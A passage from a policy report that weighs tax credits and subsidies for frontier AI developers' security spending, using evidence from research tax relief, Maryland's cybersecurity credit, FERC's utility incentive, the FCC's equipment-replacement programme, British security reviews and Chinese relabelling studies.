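| 0 | none | $112 million | none |
| 0.5 | $69 million | $129 million | $0.54 |
| 1 | $149 million | $149 million | $1.00 |
| 2 | $348 million | $199 million | $1.75 |
| 4 | $967 million | $354 million | $2.73 |

The elasticity of about 0.6 in the invented example follows from its breach function. The real elasticity could be anywhere in the table.

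One of the highest estimates comes from the United Kingdom, which has offered two kinds of research tax relief. In August 2008, it raised the limit on company assets for the more generous kind from €43 million to €86 million. *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2023) compares companies just below and just above the new limit. Research cost less for those below it, but the companies were otherwise very similar, so a sudden difference in research at the limit is good evidence that the tax relief caused it.

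The working-paper version, *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?*, reports that companies just below the limit spent £63,387 a year more on research from 2009 to 2011 than those just above it. The average before the change was £73,977. The implied elasticity is about 4, with a wide margin of error that excludes only values below 1.4. The companies below the limit also filed more patents, so they were not simply relabelling other spending as research. Most of the response came from companies that already did research, and it was concentrated in industries where firms hold little cash.

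The working paper also estimates how much research the relief produced for each pound of tax revenue lost: £3.90 for smaller companies that used it as a deduction, £2.90 for loss-making ones that took it as cash, and £1.90 for large companies. The last figure is only tentative encouragement for frontier developers, because Dechezleprêtre and colleagues assumed how large companies responded rather than measuring it. They used an elasticity of 1.4, the lowest value consistent with their results for smaller companies, and they warn against applying those results to firms of every size.

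American evidence on equipment covers a wider range of firms. *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (Zwick and Mahon, 2017) used tax records from more than 120,000 companies to study "bonus depreciation", which let firms deduct more of the cost of equipment in the year they bought it. The total deduction stayed the same but came sooner. Firms benefit most when they would normally write the equipment off slowly, so the paper compared industries that buy long-lived equipment with those that buy short-lived equipment.

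They estimate that the policy raised eligible investment by 10.4 per cent between 2001 and 2004 and by 16.9 per cent between 2008 and 2010. Investment in buildings, which mostly didn't qualify, showed no detectable change. Small firms responded 95 per cent more strongly than big ones, and firms with little cash responded more than twice as strongly as firms with plenty.

The firms seem to have cared much more about immediate cash than about the long-run value of the tax break. At the 35 per cent tax rate of the time, a 50 per cent bonus on $1 million of computers was worth only about $20,000 over the life of the equipment, but it cut the first year's tax bill by $140,000. Zwick and Mahon think that either a shortage of cash or fixed costs of investing could explain the strong response. Under the second explanation, a small incentive has a large effect on a firm that is already close to making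 a big purchase. They found weaker responses among firms that were very likely or very unlikely to invest anyway, as one would expect if protection comes in steps.

Reviews of the wider literature are mostly favourable. *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026) covers about twenty years of studies of research grants and tax credits, and concludes that both raise private research spending. But it also describes a 2016 analysis that combined 52 studies and adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results. That analysis found that public support did not displace private research but added only a little to it. The Congressional Research Service puts older estimates of the elasticity at around 1 and newer ones between 2 and 4.

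### Whether frontier developers would respond in the same way

The companies in the UK study had assets of around €86 million, while Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in 2026. If tax incentives work mainly by giving cash to firms that are short of it, they will do much less for a leading developer.

The most relevant evidence comes from *How effective are R&D tax incentives?* (Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues, 2025), which examines why studies of individual firms find much larger effects than studies of whole economies. It combines research surveys with tax records from 19 OECD countries between 2000 and 2021 to measure how research changed when a country changed its tax rules for firms of a given size in a given industry. The elasticity was above 1.5 for small and medium-sized firms that did relatively little research. It was lower by 1.1 for large firms and by 0.8 for research-intensive ones,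 and was essentially zero for firms that were both large and research-intensive.

Large, research-intensive firms receive much of the tax relief in most countries. These firms adjusted more slowly than smaller ones, but Appelt and colleagues found that their response was much smaller even in the long run. The average effect is therefore modest, with a dollar of relief associated with about 60 cents of additional research. Fewer than half of the firms that do research receive any relief, which also makes the incentives look weaker in national statistics.

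Frontier developers are large and research-intensive. If their security spending responded to the incentive the way research spending does at such firms, the top row of the elasticity table would apply, and the whole $112 million would be a windfall.

The response may be somewhat larger for security. Research-intensive firms may do research regardless of the tax rules because it is their core business. Security is not a frontier developer's core business, and a developer that sees it as an overhead may be more sensitive to its price. Zwick and Mahon also found a substantial response among the largest 5 per cent of firms in their data, only about a fifth below the investment-weighted average. However, the response could be smaller because security can slow a company down, while research and equipment help it grow.

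None of these studies measured security spending, so the elasticity for a frontier developer remains a guess. A small developer with little cash may well respond like the companies in the UK study. For leading developers, a cautious government would assume an elasticity well below 1. That makes a volume credit expensive and strengthens the case for paying only when a developer reaches a specified level of protection.

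### How US tax law treats security spending now

A new credit would add to tax rules that already favour much of this spending. The 2025 tax law restored the immediate deduction of research costs and first-year deductions for machinery and equipment, according to the Tax Foundation. Expanding first-year deductions, the policy Zwick and Mahon studied, would therefore add little incentive, except for buildings.

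| Security spending | Deduction | Research credit |
|---|---|---|
| Guards and staff who monitor the network | Immediate | No |
| Engineers developing a new protective technology | Immediate | Probably |
| Security software bought from a supplier | Immediate | No |
| Security software written for the firm's own use | Immediate | Usually not, with exceptions |
| Servers and network equipment | Mostly immediate | No |
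| A secure office building | Spread over many years | No |

The research credit covers wages, supplies and rented computing time, but only for work that involves experimentation and aims at a new or better product or process. It generally excludes software developed for internal use, unless the work meets IRS conditions. The accounting firm UHY's view that custom security software often qualifies is therefore optimistic for tools a developer uses only to guard its own weights.

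In the invented example, an effective rate of 8.2 per cent would raise the firm's security budget by only about $24 million, even if all its security spending qualified for the research credit. The credit may also shift spending away from security, because a developer gets public money for paying an engineer to invent a more efficient training method but usually gets none for paying someone to monitor the systems that store it.

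The invented example ignores ordinary corporate tax, but this makes little difference because the tax reduces the cost and the benefit of security by the same proportion. At a tax rate of 21 per cent, a dollar of deductible security costs the firm 79 cents, and the firm keeps 79 cents of each dollar of profit that security saves. A credit would preserve this balance if it followed the rule for the research credit, under which companies must reduce their deduction by the amount of the credit or accept a smaller credit. A 25 per cent credit would then cut the after-tax cost of a dollar of security by a quarter, from 79 cents to about 59 cents.

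A large AI developer could get less from a tax incentive than the headline rate suggests because of how the incentive interacts with other taxes. Bloomberg Law's *OBBBA Restores R&E Expensing, Alters Multinational Tax Strategy* (2026) explains that immediate deductions may change a company's exposure to the corporate alternative minimum tax.

### Firms that owe too little tax

Under the rules for the research credit, a developer that owes no tax this year could apply a non-refundable credit to the previous year's tax or carry it forward for up to 20 years. If the developer became profitable after five years, a 25 per cent credit would be worth 15.5 per cent today at a discount rate of 10 per cent. At that value, the firm in the invented example would add $48 million of security instead of $85 million.

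Even that may be too optimistic. Zwick and Mahon found no detectable response to bonus depreciation among firms whose deductions would not reduce their current tax, even though those firms could carry the deductions forward to later years. Profitable firms with large past losses to deduct responded less than those with small ones. Firms that would have to wait for tax savings seem to give them almost no weight when deciding what to buy.

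A profitable developer could also have trouble using a security credit. The research credit belongs to a group of business credits that together can offset only about 75 per cent of a company's income tax. A developer that owes $1 billion in income tax and has $10 billion of research that qualifies at the effective rate of 8.2 per cent would earn $820 million in research credits but could use only $750 million that year. If Congress put a security credit in the same group, the developer would have to carry more credits forward and would gain nothing from the new one that year.

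US law makes an exception for start-ups, which can use up to $500,000 of the research credit a year against payroll taxes. To qualify, a company must have annual receipts of no more than $5 million and must have had no receipts before the past five years. A frontier developer is unlikely to meet these conditions.

Congress could make a security credit refundable, exempt it from the 75 per cent limit, or let larger firms use it against payroll taxes. Refundability would reach the most firms, including developers with no taxable profit, but it would cost more because the government would have to pay credits that might otherwise have expired unused. The UK's cash payments to smaller loss-making companies show that such a scheme can operate. However, the estimate of £2.90 of research per pound relies on the same elasticity as the estimate for profitable companies, so it is not separate evidence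 of how firms without profits respond.

### The shortage of security staff

More money produces more security only if developers can hire people to do the work. Wages made up 70 per cent of the spending that qualified for the US research credit in 2014, and the Congressional Research Service warns that part of the credit may raise researchers' pay rather than the amount of research. A security incentive could likewise raise the pay of specialists who can defend a network against a foreign intelligence service, since few people have that experience and several developers would be competing to hire them.

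If salaries were also 70 per cent of security spending, and extra demand raised them by 10 per cent, each unit of protection would cost 7 per cent more. With a 25 per cent credit, the firm in the example would spend $547 million but get only as much protection as $511 million would have bought before. The added protection would be worth $64 million at the old prices, instead of $85 million. In the extreme case, where all the spending went on specialists whose number was fixed, their pay could rise by a third and cancel out the credit.

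Higher pay would eventually attract more security specialists, but training and background checks take time. Meanwhile, developers might hire specialists away from banks, hospitals or the government, leaving those employers less secure and offsetting some of the overall gain. A developer can buy servers more quickly than it can build a team, so a credit introduced suddenly at a high rate would probably raise salaries more than one that Congress announced in advance and phased in.

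## What happened when governments paid for security elsewhere

Research credits are only an indirect guide to how firms respond when a government pays for security. Four schemes that subsidised security itself provide useful evidence: a tax credit in Maryland, a pricing incentive for American electric utilities, a fund for replacing Chinese telecoms equipment, and part-funded security reviews for British start-ups. None was designed for frontier AI developers, and three had size limits that excluded the largest firms. The published results are mostly counts of claims, applications or finished projects. They include no comparison with similar unsubsidised firms, so they are better evidence of take-up than of whether security improved.

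### Maryland's tax credit for small firms

Since 2018 Maryland has let small businesses take half the net price of cybersecurity products and services off their state income tax. According to the Maryland Department of Commerce's *Buy Maryland Cybersecurity Tax Credit (BMC)*, a buyer must have fewer than 50 employees in the state and can claim up to $50,000 a year. It must buy from a certified Maryland seller, and one seller's customers can together claim no more than $200,000 a year. The state can award $4 million in credits a year.

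Few businesses claimed Maryland's 50 per cent cybersecurity credit, although its rate was twice what Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed for AI and studies of research credits have found that small firms respond most strongly. *Evaluation of the Credit for the Purchase of Cybersecurity Technology or Services* (Hill, MacDonagh and colleagues, 2023), a review for the state legislature, found that 86 businesses had received a total of $2.1 million by June 2023. More than 100,000 Maryland firms have fewer than 50 employees, so take-up was below 0.1 per cent. From 2018 to 2022, the state awarded about $2 million of the $18 million available.

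The $50,000 limit per buyer doesn't explain this. In an average year between 2019 and 2022, 38 buyers shared about $444,000, or roughly $11,700 each, so most were probably far below the limit.

Hill and colleagues suggest several other reasons, though they did not test them. In one survey, only 37 per cent of small-business owners thought they were at risk of a cyberattack, and an owner who sees no risk won't buy protection even at half price. Some firms may have found security too expensive even with the credit, since small companies can pay several times as much per employee as large ones for the same kind of tool. The credit is also non-refundable. Many owners may never have heard of it, as the state's tax office did not list it with other business credits on its website.

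The rule about local sellers probably made things worse. Maryland wanted the scheme to support its own cybersecurity industry as well as protect small firms. In July 2023, only 25 companies were certified to sell under it. Almost half of all the credits went to customers of one of them, Epoch, Inc., which advertised the credit on its website. In 2019 the state approved $251,048 of credits for Epoch's customers, then took back $51,048 after noticing that the total exceeded the seller limit. Some sellers have also reached their limit for 2026, so the scheme is turning buyers away even though it left most of its budget unspent in past years.

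The law reserves a quarter of the money for services, such as having someone set up and monitor a firm's defences, but services made up 79 per cent of the credits. A credit for products alone would have excluded most of what these firms bought. An AI credit that covered research or equipment but not the staff who run the defences every day could have the same problem.

Nobody knows whether the credit made Maryland firms more secure. Hill and colleagues had records of claims, but no data on breaches or on what similar firms bought without the credit. The state's commerce department set an easy standard for success, writing that help to any Maryland business "counts as a successful outcome".

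There is some evidence that the credit helped pay for purchases that buyers would have made anyway. The department told the evaluators that when a seller had reached its limit and a buyer could not get the credit, the buyer typically went ahead because it had already signed a contract. These buyers are the closest thing in the evaluation to a comparison group, but they are a poor one. Some may have signed only because they expected the credit, so their behaviour doesn't show what they would have done if Maryland had never offered it.

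Just over half of the buyers claimed in only one year. Some may have needed only a one-off purchase, such as a firewall and someone to install it. Others may have been disappointed with the seller or unable to afford another year. The claims data can't separate these explanations, which have very different implications for how long the protection lasted.

The evaluators recommended that legislators consider ending the credit and look at alternatives such as grants. The Maryland Department of Commerce instead backed a bill to make the credit refundable, open it to firms of any size and raise the limit per seller to $1 million. In January 2026 testimony, the department wrote that awards since 2018 totaled just over $3 million and that use had increased in recent years (Maryland Department of Commerce, 2026). That total leaves about $1 million for the years after 2022, so the increase must have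 been small.

To estimate the cost, the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) assumed that the changes would raise awards to the full $4 million a year. Nobody has been able to test that assumption. The Senate version of the bill passed the Senate but died in a House committee, according to LegiScan's *MD SB25* (2026).

### An incentive that no utility had used

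In 2021 Congress told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity sales, to reward utilities for voluntary spending on cybersecurity. FERC did so in Order No. 893, *Incentives for Advanced Cybersecurity Investment* (2023), which took effect that July. Electricity customers, not taxpayers, pay for the rewards through slightly higher prices.

When regulators set those prices, they normally let a utility charge customers for its running costs and earn a return on its capital investments. As an incentive, the order lets the utility treat security expenses such as staff, training and network monitoring as investments and earn a return on them for up to five years.

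The spending has to materially improve the utility's security, and it has to be voluntary, which excludes anything that a law, a mandatory standard or a legal settlement already requires. FERC presumes that spending improves security if it pays for joining a federal programme for sharing information about threats, or for monitoring activity inside the utility's own network. For any other spending, the utility has to prove the improvement.

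No utility had applied by September 2024, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Why Haven’t FERC Cybersecurity Incentives Incentivized Cybersecurity Investments by Electric Utilities?* (2024), and no later application seems to have come to light. The firm's main explanation is that the incentive is too small to be worth the trouble, and a rough calculation supports this.

Suppose a utility spends $3 million on monitoring, recovers the money in five equal yearly instalments, and earns 10 per cent a year on the unrecovered balance.

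- The return is $300,000 in the first year, then $240,000, $180,000, $120,000 and $60,000.
- It adds up to $900,000, which looks like a subsidy of 30 per cent.
- But if the utility could otherwise have charged customers the full $3 million straight away, most of the return only compensates it for waiting.
- If raising money costs the utility 8 per cent a year, the whole arrangement is worth about $151,000 today, or 5 per cent of the spending.
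- If raising money costs it 10 per cent, the arrangement is worth nothing.

The utility also has to pay for the application. The law firm Morgan Lewis describes the filing as complex and open to challenge by other parties, and expects that the legal fees of a contested case would probably exceed the value of the incentive. The firm handles such filings and should know what they cost, but its explanation is an informed opinion that isn't based on asking utilities why they did not apply.

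FERC had first proposed an incentive of 200 basis points, or two percentage points, according to RTO Insider's *cybersecurity incentives* page. RTO Insider's *FERC Issues Cyber Incentives Order* reports that the commission cut a controversial provision on utilities' return on equity from the final rule. An extra two points on the whole unrecovered balance would have doubled the benefit in the example to about $302,000, or 10 per cent of the spending. That might have persuaded a few utilities, but the incentive would still have been weak. One commissioner dissented from the order and complained again in a later statement (FERC, 2023) that the majority had failed to do what Congress asked.

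Many power sellers could not easily use the incentive, because a company that sells electricity at negotiated prices would have to file a separate price based on its costs and set up accounts it doesn't otherwise need. For AI policy, the episode is mainly a warning about predicting which incentives companies will use. In 2013 the Department of Homeland Security had ranked cost recovery through regulated prices in its top tier of incentives, but when FERC offered utilities a bonus of roughly that kind, none sought it.

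FERC's incentive for complying early with future rules is more promising. A utility that meets a new security standard early can earn the incentive until the standard becomes mandatory, so an upgrade made in January for a July deadline qualifies for six months. In the $3 million example, six months of return is at most $150,000, which is unlikely to make a utility upgrade sooner. A government that planned compulsory standards for AI could offer a larger payment for early compliance and get some of the protection sooner.

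### Paying carriers to remove Chinese equipment

The largest of the four schemes pays American phone and internet companies to remove, replace and dispose of equipment made by the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. Congress created the scheme because it considered such equipment a threat to national security. PolicyRisk's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program* explains that companies with up to 10 million customers can apply. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs the scheme and aims to cover all reasonable costs, which makes it much more generous than Maryland's credit.

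The FCC's program to reimburse carriers didn't have enough money at first. Congress provided $1.9 billion, but the FCC approved $4.98 billion in costs, according to its *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). In 2022 the FCC therefore gave carriers only 39.5 per cent of their approved amounts. In December 2024 Congress let the agency borrow the remaining $3.08 billion, and in spring 2025 the FCC raised funding for carriers with up to two million customers to 100 per cent. Most of those carriers then had until May 2026 to finish the work.

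By June 2026, carriers had certified 53 of these 126 projects as complete, up from 13 six months earlier, as Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) reports. Most of the others had received extensions. The FCC had approved claims worth about $1.49 billion. An auction of radio frequencies has since raised enough to repay the loan, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury*.

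This timing suggests that partial funding produced few finished projects. Carriers had 39.5 per cent of the money for nearly three years and reported a lack of funds as a major obstacle. Most of the completions came after they had the full amount. But the May 2026 deadline also pushed carriers to finish, and some would have been close to done by then anyway. No carrier had full funding from the start, so there is no group to compare with those that had only partial funding.

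In 2025 the FCC also approved partial funding for Level 3 Communications, whose applications it had earlier turned down for lack of money. The funding covers about 30 per cent of the company's estimated costs, and Level 3 has until May 2027 to finish the work. If it does, that would suggest that a big company can manage with much less than full reimbursement.

Carriers still faced practical obstacles after full funding. In their latest updates, about 35 per cent reported trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17 per cent in the previous report. The share reporting labour shortages rose from 9 to 15 per cent, and about 11 per cent had trouble with permits or site access. Carriers also complained of higher prices and competition for the same equipment. This fits the earlier worry that a sudden subsidy for AI security would raise the pay of scarce specialists, although bad weather and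 general supply problems also contributed to the carriers' difficulties.

The FCC has put a lot of effort into preventing waste. Reviewers compare each claim with a catalogue of expected prices, and they compare the new equipment's capabilities with the old equipment's, which makes it harder for a carrier to get a free upgrade. By the end of May 2026 the programme had received 57,743 claims, and reviewers took about two weeks on average to deal with each one.

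The agency reports that less than 0.1 per cent of payments were improper. That figure counts only payments that broke the rules, so it doesn't show whether carriers could have done the same job for less, or whether they would soon have replaced some of the equipment anyway because it was old.

The programme also relies on inspections. In May 2026 the FCC proposed fining Stealth Communications Services $14,000 for refusing to let inspectors into two sites. A fine that small would not deter a frontier developer, but a company that breaks the programme's rules and doesn't fix the violation must repay all the money it has received from the programme.

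Of the four schemes, this one has the best evidence of a physical result, because inspectors can check that equipment is gone. No public estimate exists of how much spying its removal prevented. Carriers may still have other weaknesses that foreign intelligence services can use, and nobody has measured how often those services used the old equipment.

### Security reviews for British start-ups

Britain's scheme is far smaller, but its purpose is the closest to protecting AI secrets. It pays for security experts to visit young technology companies and advise them on protecting their ideas from theft by foreign states and others. A pilot opened in January 2024, according to the University of Bristol's *UKRI Innovate UK Secure Innovations grant supported pilot initiative now open* (2024).

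According to Innovate UK's *Secure Innovation Security Reviews*, a review now costs £3,000, of which the government pays £2,500 and the company £500. The company also gets a £300 voucher towards a basic cybersecurity certificate. To qualify, it must have fewer than 250 people and work in a sensitive or strategically important field, which includes AI. The reviewer looks at how the company handles staff, suppliers and incidents as well as its computers, and the company must take part in a follow-up after six months.

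The government's launch announcement, *New backing for small businesses to protect their intellectual property*, gave a figure of up to 500 companies. The current round has just over 300 grants, and Innovate UK plans to support up to 1,000 companies by 2029. At £2,500 per company, supporting 1,000 would cost £2.5 million, plus up to £300,000 for the vouchers, plus running costs. These figures are maximums, and the number of completed reviews does not appear to be public.

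Business West's *Secure Innovation Security Review Scheme for UK Tech Startups Launched* reports that, in a survey of pilot participants, 98 per cent felt able to identify the threats to their business after the review and 89 per cent thought their £500 was good value. These figures don't show whether the companies could in fact identify threats or stop them. The companies also paid only a sixth of the price, so their answers don't show that the review was worth the other £2,500.

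The subsidy covers only the advice, so a company has to pay for any improvements itself. The scheme doesn't check whether the company makes them or certify the result. A visit may still be the most useful thing the government could buy for an owner who doesn't realise the company is a target. It would have addressed one of the likely reasons Maryland firms ignored a 50 per cent discount.

Maryland has also planned a pilot that uses federal money to give 40 small businesses both advice and equipment. According to Hill and colleagues, contractors would scan each firm's systems, train its staff, and then install the most urgently needed hardware and software, for up to $10,000 per firm. Their evaluation came too early to include results. This design makes it likely that the money is spent on a known weakness, whereas a tax credit pays for whatever the firm decides to buy.

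The British scheme could produce much better evidence at little extra cost. It gives grants to eligible companies in the order they apply, so officials could compare the last companies to get a grant with those that applied shortly after the money ran out. They would have to send both groups the same follow-up questions. Early applicants may care more about security than late ones, but officials could avoid that problem by choosing among eligible applicants by lottery.

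### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | Who qualified | Support | Take-up | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland tax credit | Firms with fewer than 50 employees in the state | 50 per cent, up to $50,000 a year | 86 firms and $2.1 million by June 2023 | Counts of claims, with signs of windfall |
| FERC incentive for utilities | Utilities with regulated prices | A return on voluntary security spending for up to five years | No applications by September 2024 | None, because nobody used it |
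| Removal of Chinese equipment | Carriers with up to 10 million customers | All reasonable costs, though at first only 39.5 per cent of them | 126 projects for smaller carriers, 53 of them complete by June 2026 | Finished projects, which inspectors can check |
| British security reviews | Firms with fewer than 250 people in selected fields | £2,500 of a £3,000 review | Room for up to 1,000 firms by 2029 | Participants' own opinions |

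In the United States, the FCC offered to pay carriers for a specific job, told them what it expected the job to cost, and received more requests than it could fund. FERC offered utilities a small bonus for spending they had to justify in a legal process, and received no requests. Take-up seems to depend heavily on the size of the payment compared with the effort of getting it, and the headline rate can be a poor guide to what a firm will receive. FERC's 10 per cent return was worth 5 per cent or less in the example, and a Maryland firm with no tax bill got nothing from a 50 per cent credit.

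High take-up would not have shown that Maryland's credit worked, either. If every small firm that already bought security from a certified seller had claimed the credit, the state would have spent more, possibly without improving anyone's defences.

Maryland had only 86 buyers in five and a half years, which would have left far too few firms near the 50-employee limit for evaluators to compare those just above it with those just below. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues used this kind of comparison to study British research tax relief.

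### How much applies to frontier developers

Most of the reasons for Maryland's low take-up would not apply to a leading AI developer. Such a company knows it is a target and employs people whose job is to find tax credits. In the invented example, a 25 per cent volume credit was worth $133 million to the developer, so it would claim the credit even if doing so cost $5 million in legal and accounting fees.

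A government should therefore expect nearly every eligible frontier developer to claim the incentive, and worry more about windfall than about low take-up. Low take-up in Maryland at least kept the cost to about $2.1 million over five and a half years, whereas a single developer's windfall in the example was $112 million.

Secrecy is the most likely reason for a developer not to apply for a subsidy. To claim the money, a company has to tell someone what security it has bought and perhaps let them inspect it. For a small carrier this is mostly a nuisance, but a detailed description of how a developer guards its weights would be valuable to a thief. Innovate UK lets only selected people in four public bodies see each company's review. A subsidy for frontier developers would need tighter restrictions, and the officials who handled claims would become targets.

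Restricting suppliers would also be riskier for AI than it was in Maryland. If a government subsidised only a short list of certified products, most developers might end up with the same ones. Those products could be better than what each developer would have chosen alone, but a flaw in one would expose several frontier models at once.

The delays in the telecoms programme are worrying. Congress first provided money in 2020, and by June 2026 carriers had finished 42 per cent of the projects for smaller companies. Frontier models go out of date much faster than that. Part of the delay came from the funding gap. A developer with as much cash as Anthropic could cover such a gap until the government paid, but a smaller developer might stop halfway, as some carriers seem to have done. Money would not speed up permits for a secure building or deliveries of specialised hardware for either developer.

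The FCC also had an easier job, because it could name the equipment that had to be removed and compare prices across thousands of similar invoices. Few developers will build an isolated network for frontier training, and each will build it differently, so there would be no standard prices to compare against. The FCC's approach would work much better for simple parts of AI security, such as hardware login keys for staff, but developers probably need the least help with those.

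FERC's incentive covers only voluntary spending. If the US administration's framework for AI models comes to require good security, a subsidy with the same rule would stop covering it. The rule saves public money, because companies have to meet a legal requirement whether or not anyone pays them. But it could give developers a reason to oppose new requirements, since each one would reduce their subsidy.

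The telecoms programme shows that Congress will sometimes pay billions of dollars to secure private companies' networks. But after providing the first $1.9 billion, Congress took about four years to fund the programme fully, and the carriers that received most of the help were small. Legislators may be less willing to give similar sums to some of the richest companies in the world.

An AI scheme would be even harder to evaluate than these four, because there is no large group of similar companies to compare and counting thefts would not help. Officials could run the same mock attacks on each developer before the subsidy began and again a year later. They could also start paying some developers a year before others, although those that had to wait would object.

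## Defining and checking the security that qualifies

A law that pays for AI security has to define what qualifies for payment. Officials could pay for inputs such as guards and encryption hardware, for practices that an assessor certifies, or for results such as keeping government hackers away from the weights. Inputs are the easiest to check, but a developer can buy them without becoming much more secure.

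### Paying for inputs

An input rule lists the kinds of spending that qualify, and the developer claims a credit for a share of that spending. An auditor checks invoices, payroll records and contracts against the list, which is ordinary tax work and requires little knowledge of security. But the rule rewards purchases whether or not the developer uses them well. For example, a developer could claim the credit for a monitoring system without employing anyone to read its alerts.

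Wages are harder to check than equipment. Suppose 200 engineers, each costing $500,000 a year, spend a tenth of their time on security and the rest on making training faster. An honest claim would cover $10 million of their pay. If the developer reports three-tenths instead, it claims $30 million and gains an extra $5 million from a 25 per cent credit. To disprove the claim, an auditor would need a record of what each engineer did all year.

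### How much spending firms relabel

The best evidence on relabelling comes from research tax cuts in China. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies the InnoCom programme, which taxed profits at 15 per cent for firms that spent at least a minimum share of their sales on research and met some other conditions. A 2008 reform cut the ordinary rate for domestic firms from 33 per cent to 25 per cent and set the minimum research share at 6 per cent of sales for small firms, 4 per cent for medium ones and 3 per cent for large ones.

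This gives firms just below the minimum a strong reason to relabel other spending as research. For example, a large firm with sales of 1,000 million yuan and profits of 100 million might spend 25 million on research, 5 million below the minimum. If it reclassifies 5 million of office costs as research, its tax bill falls from 25 million to 15 million.

Chen and colleagues used tax records from about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year between 2008 and 2011, and earlier survey data. They measured relabelling in three steps.

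1. They plotted research spending as a share of sales and found that firms clustered at the minimum for their own size group. Large foreign-owned firms, which had enjoyed low tax rates of their own, began to cluster there only after the reform removed those rates.
2. They looked at other administrative expenses, such as office salaries and travel, which Chinese accounting rules put in the same category as research. Among large firms, these expenses dropped suddenly at the minimum by 0.8 per cent of sales, or about a quarter of the research a firm had to report.
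3. Firms choose whether to join the programme, so the drop alone does not measure its effect. The researchers therefore fitted a model in which each firm weighs real research, relabelling and staying out.

They estimate that relabelling made up 24.2 per cent of reported research on average, ranging from 4.3 per cent for a firm at the tenth percentile to 42.3 per cent at the ninetieth. The tax cut also increased real research, by 16.4 per cent at the median participating firm. Some of the drop in administrative expenses may have come from firms counting their research more carefully. Assuming that this explained a quarter of the drop made little difference to the model's other estimates.

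The share could be quite different for American AI developers. Chen and colleagues think relabelling is probably a bigger problem in developing economies, and the British firms' extra patents suggest that at least some of their new research was real. But much of a developer's ordinary engineering has some security purpose, so it may be easy to relabel.

If the developer in the invented example relabelled spending at the Chinese average rate and its real security spending stayed at $532 million, it would report $702 million. A 25 per cent volume credit would then cost the government $176 million instead of $133 million. The ideal incremental credit would cost $64 million instead of $21 million, because all the relabelled spending would be above the baseline. Relabelling removes part of the advantage of an incremental credit.

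More generous incentives lead to more relabelling. When Chen and colleagues cut the special tax rate from 21 to 10 per cent in one set of simulations, the relabelled share rose by almost ten percentage points. This supports the earlier worry about relabelling under a 75 per cent security credit.

The study also compared the Chinese programme with an American-style credit for research above a baseline. Without relabelling, the credit produced real research at a much lower cost. When firms relabelled 24 per cent of the research they reported, the credit was more expensive, with a tax cost 4.13 times the extra research, against 2.5 times for the Chinese programme. The two policies cost the same when relabelling under the credit was about 14 per cent. Chinese officials could concentrate on the firms that applied, each of which needed a special audit, while a general credit would spread auditors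 across many more firms.

There are only a few frontier developers, so officials could audit them closely under either design. For AI security, the study therefore supports hiring good auditors more strongly than setting a minimum level of spending.

### Paying for certified practices

A practice rule pays a developer for working in a specified way, such as requiring two people to approve every transfer of weights. It rewards using security measures rather than just buying them. RAND's security levels provide a starting list of measures, although Mitch and colleagues call them preliminary benchmarks. Checking compliance is more expensive than under an input rule, because an assessor has to watch systems working, read logs and interview staff.

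Officials can write the requirements as detailed instructions or as objectives. Detailed instructions are easier to enforce, but a firm may follow them all and assume it is secure. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that contains dangerous chemicals. A rule requiring a fence would make little sense on an open campus, where controlling entry to the building would work better. An objective such as "limit access to the chemicals" allows this, but assessors may disagree about whether a site has met it.

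The payment card industry's security standard gives detailed instructions but lets a company use a different measure if it can show that the measure achieves the same objective. This approach would suit frontier AI, where methods change quickly and assessors would have only a few plans to read.

A developer can game a practice rule by certifying one well-protected system while keeping copies of the weights elsewhere, or by tightening security just before an assessment. The required security level also matters. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites a December 2026 Financial Times report that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes the same report as placing them below SL3.

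If the ratings are right, a payment for reaching SL3 would buy only a small improvement at these two companies, and perhaps none. A payment for SL4 would buy protection against many state attackers. The assessor would also be under pressure to be generous, because a rating of "at" rather than "just below" could decide whether a company receives a very large payment.

### How certification has failed elsewhere

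The simplest failure that Mitch and colleagues found in the seven American security regimes they studied was letting companies vouch for their own security. The Department of Defense relied on its contractors' word about their cybersecurity until auditors checked a sample in 2019 and found basic failings, including missing multi-factor authentication. Many contractors now need an independent assessment. Health regulators also relied on self-assessment at first, then found widespread violations when they began their own audits.

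Independent checks fail when there are too few people to do them. The US rules on health data cover more than a million organisations. Between 2010 and 2023 the number of investigators fell by 30 per cent, while complaints and incidents rose substantially. At one point there were only 60 investigators, or one for more than 16,000 organisations. A government watchdog also found in 2024 that the audits were too narrow to assess how well organisations protected electronic records.

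Payment card companies rely partly on automated scans of merchants' networks. Researchers who tested the scanning tools found that some missed known flaws, and that companies with serious weaknesses had received certificates. Any automated test of AI developers' security could have the same problem, particularly if developers can run it privately and fix only what it detects.

Standards also go out of date. The Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and some plants no longer found it relevant. The department's legal authority to enforce its security rules for these plants then expired in 2023. A list of AI security measures would go out of date much faster, but the proposed 25 per cent credit would last ten years.

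Slow approval can also lead organisations to use unapproved systems. The federal programme that authorises cloud services could not keep up with applications, and some agencies used services it had not approved. A developer waiting months for approval of a secure system might likewise train its next model on an unapproved one.

Having few developers to inspect would make staffing easier, but inspectors would still need rare skills. Mitch and colleagues could not tell which of the seven regimes produced the best security, because there is little public data on how secure the regulated organisations are.

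### Paying for results

Under a result rule, the government pays a developer if a government team tries to steal its weights and fails. This rewards any measure that works, including those that require no purchase, such as letting fewer people use the weights. The payment could therefore compensate a developer for research slowed by such restrictions.

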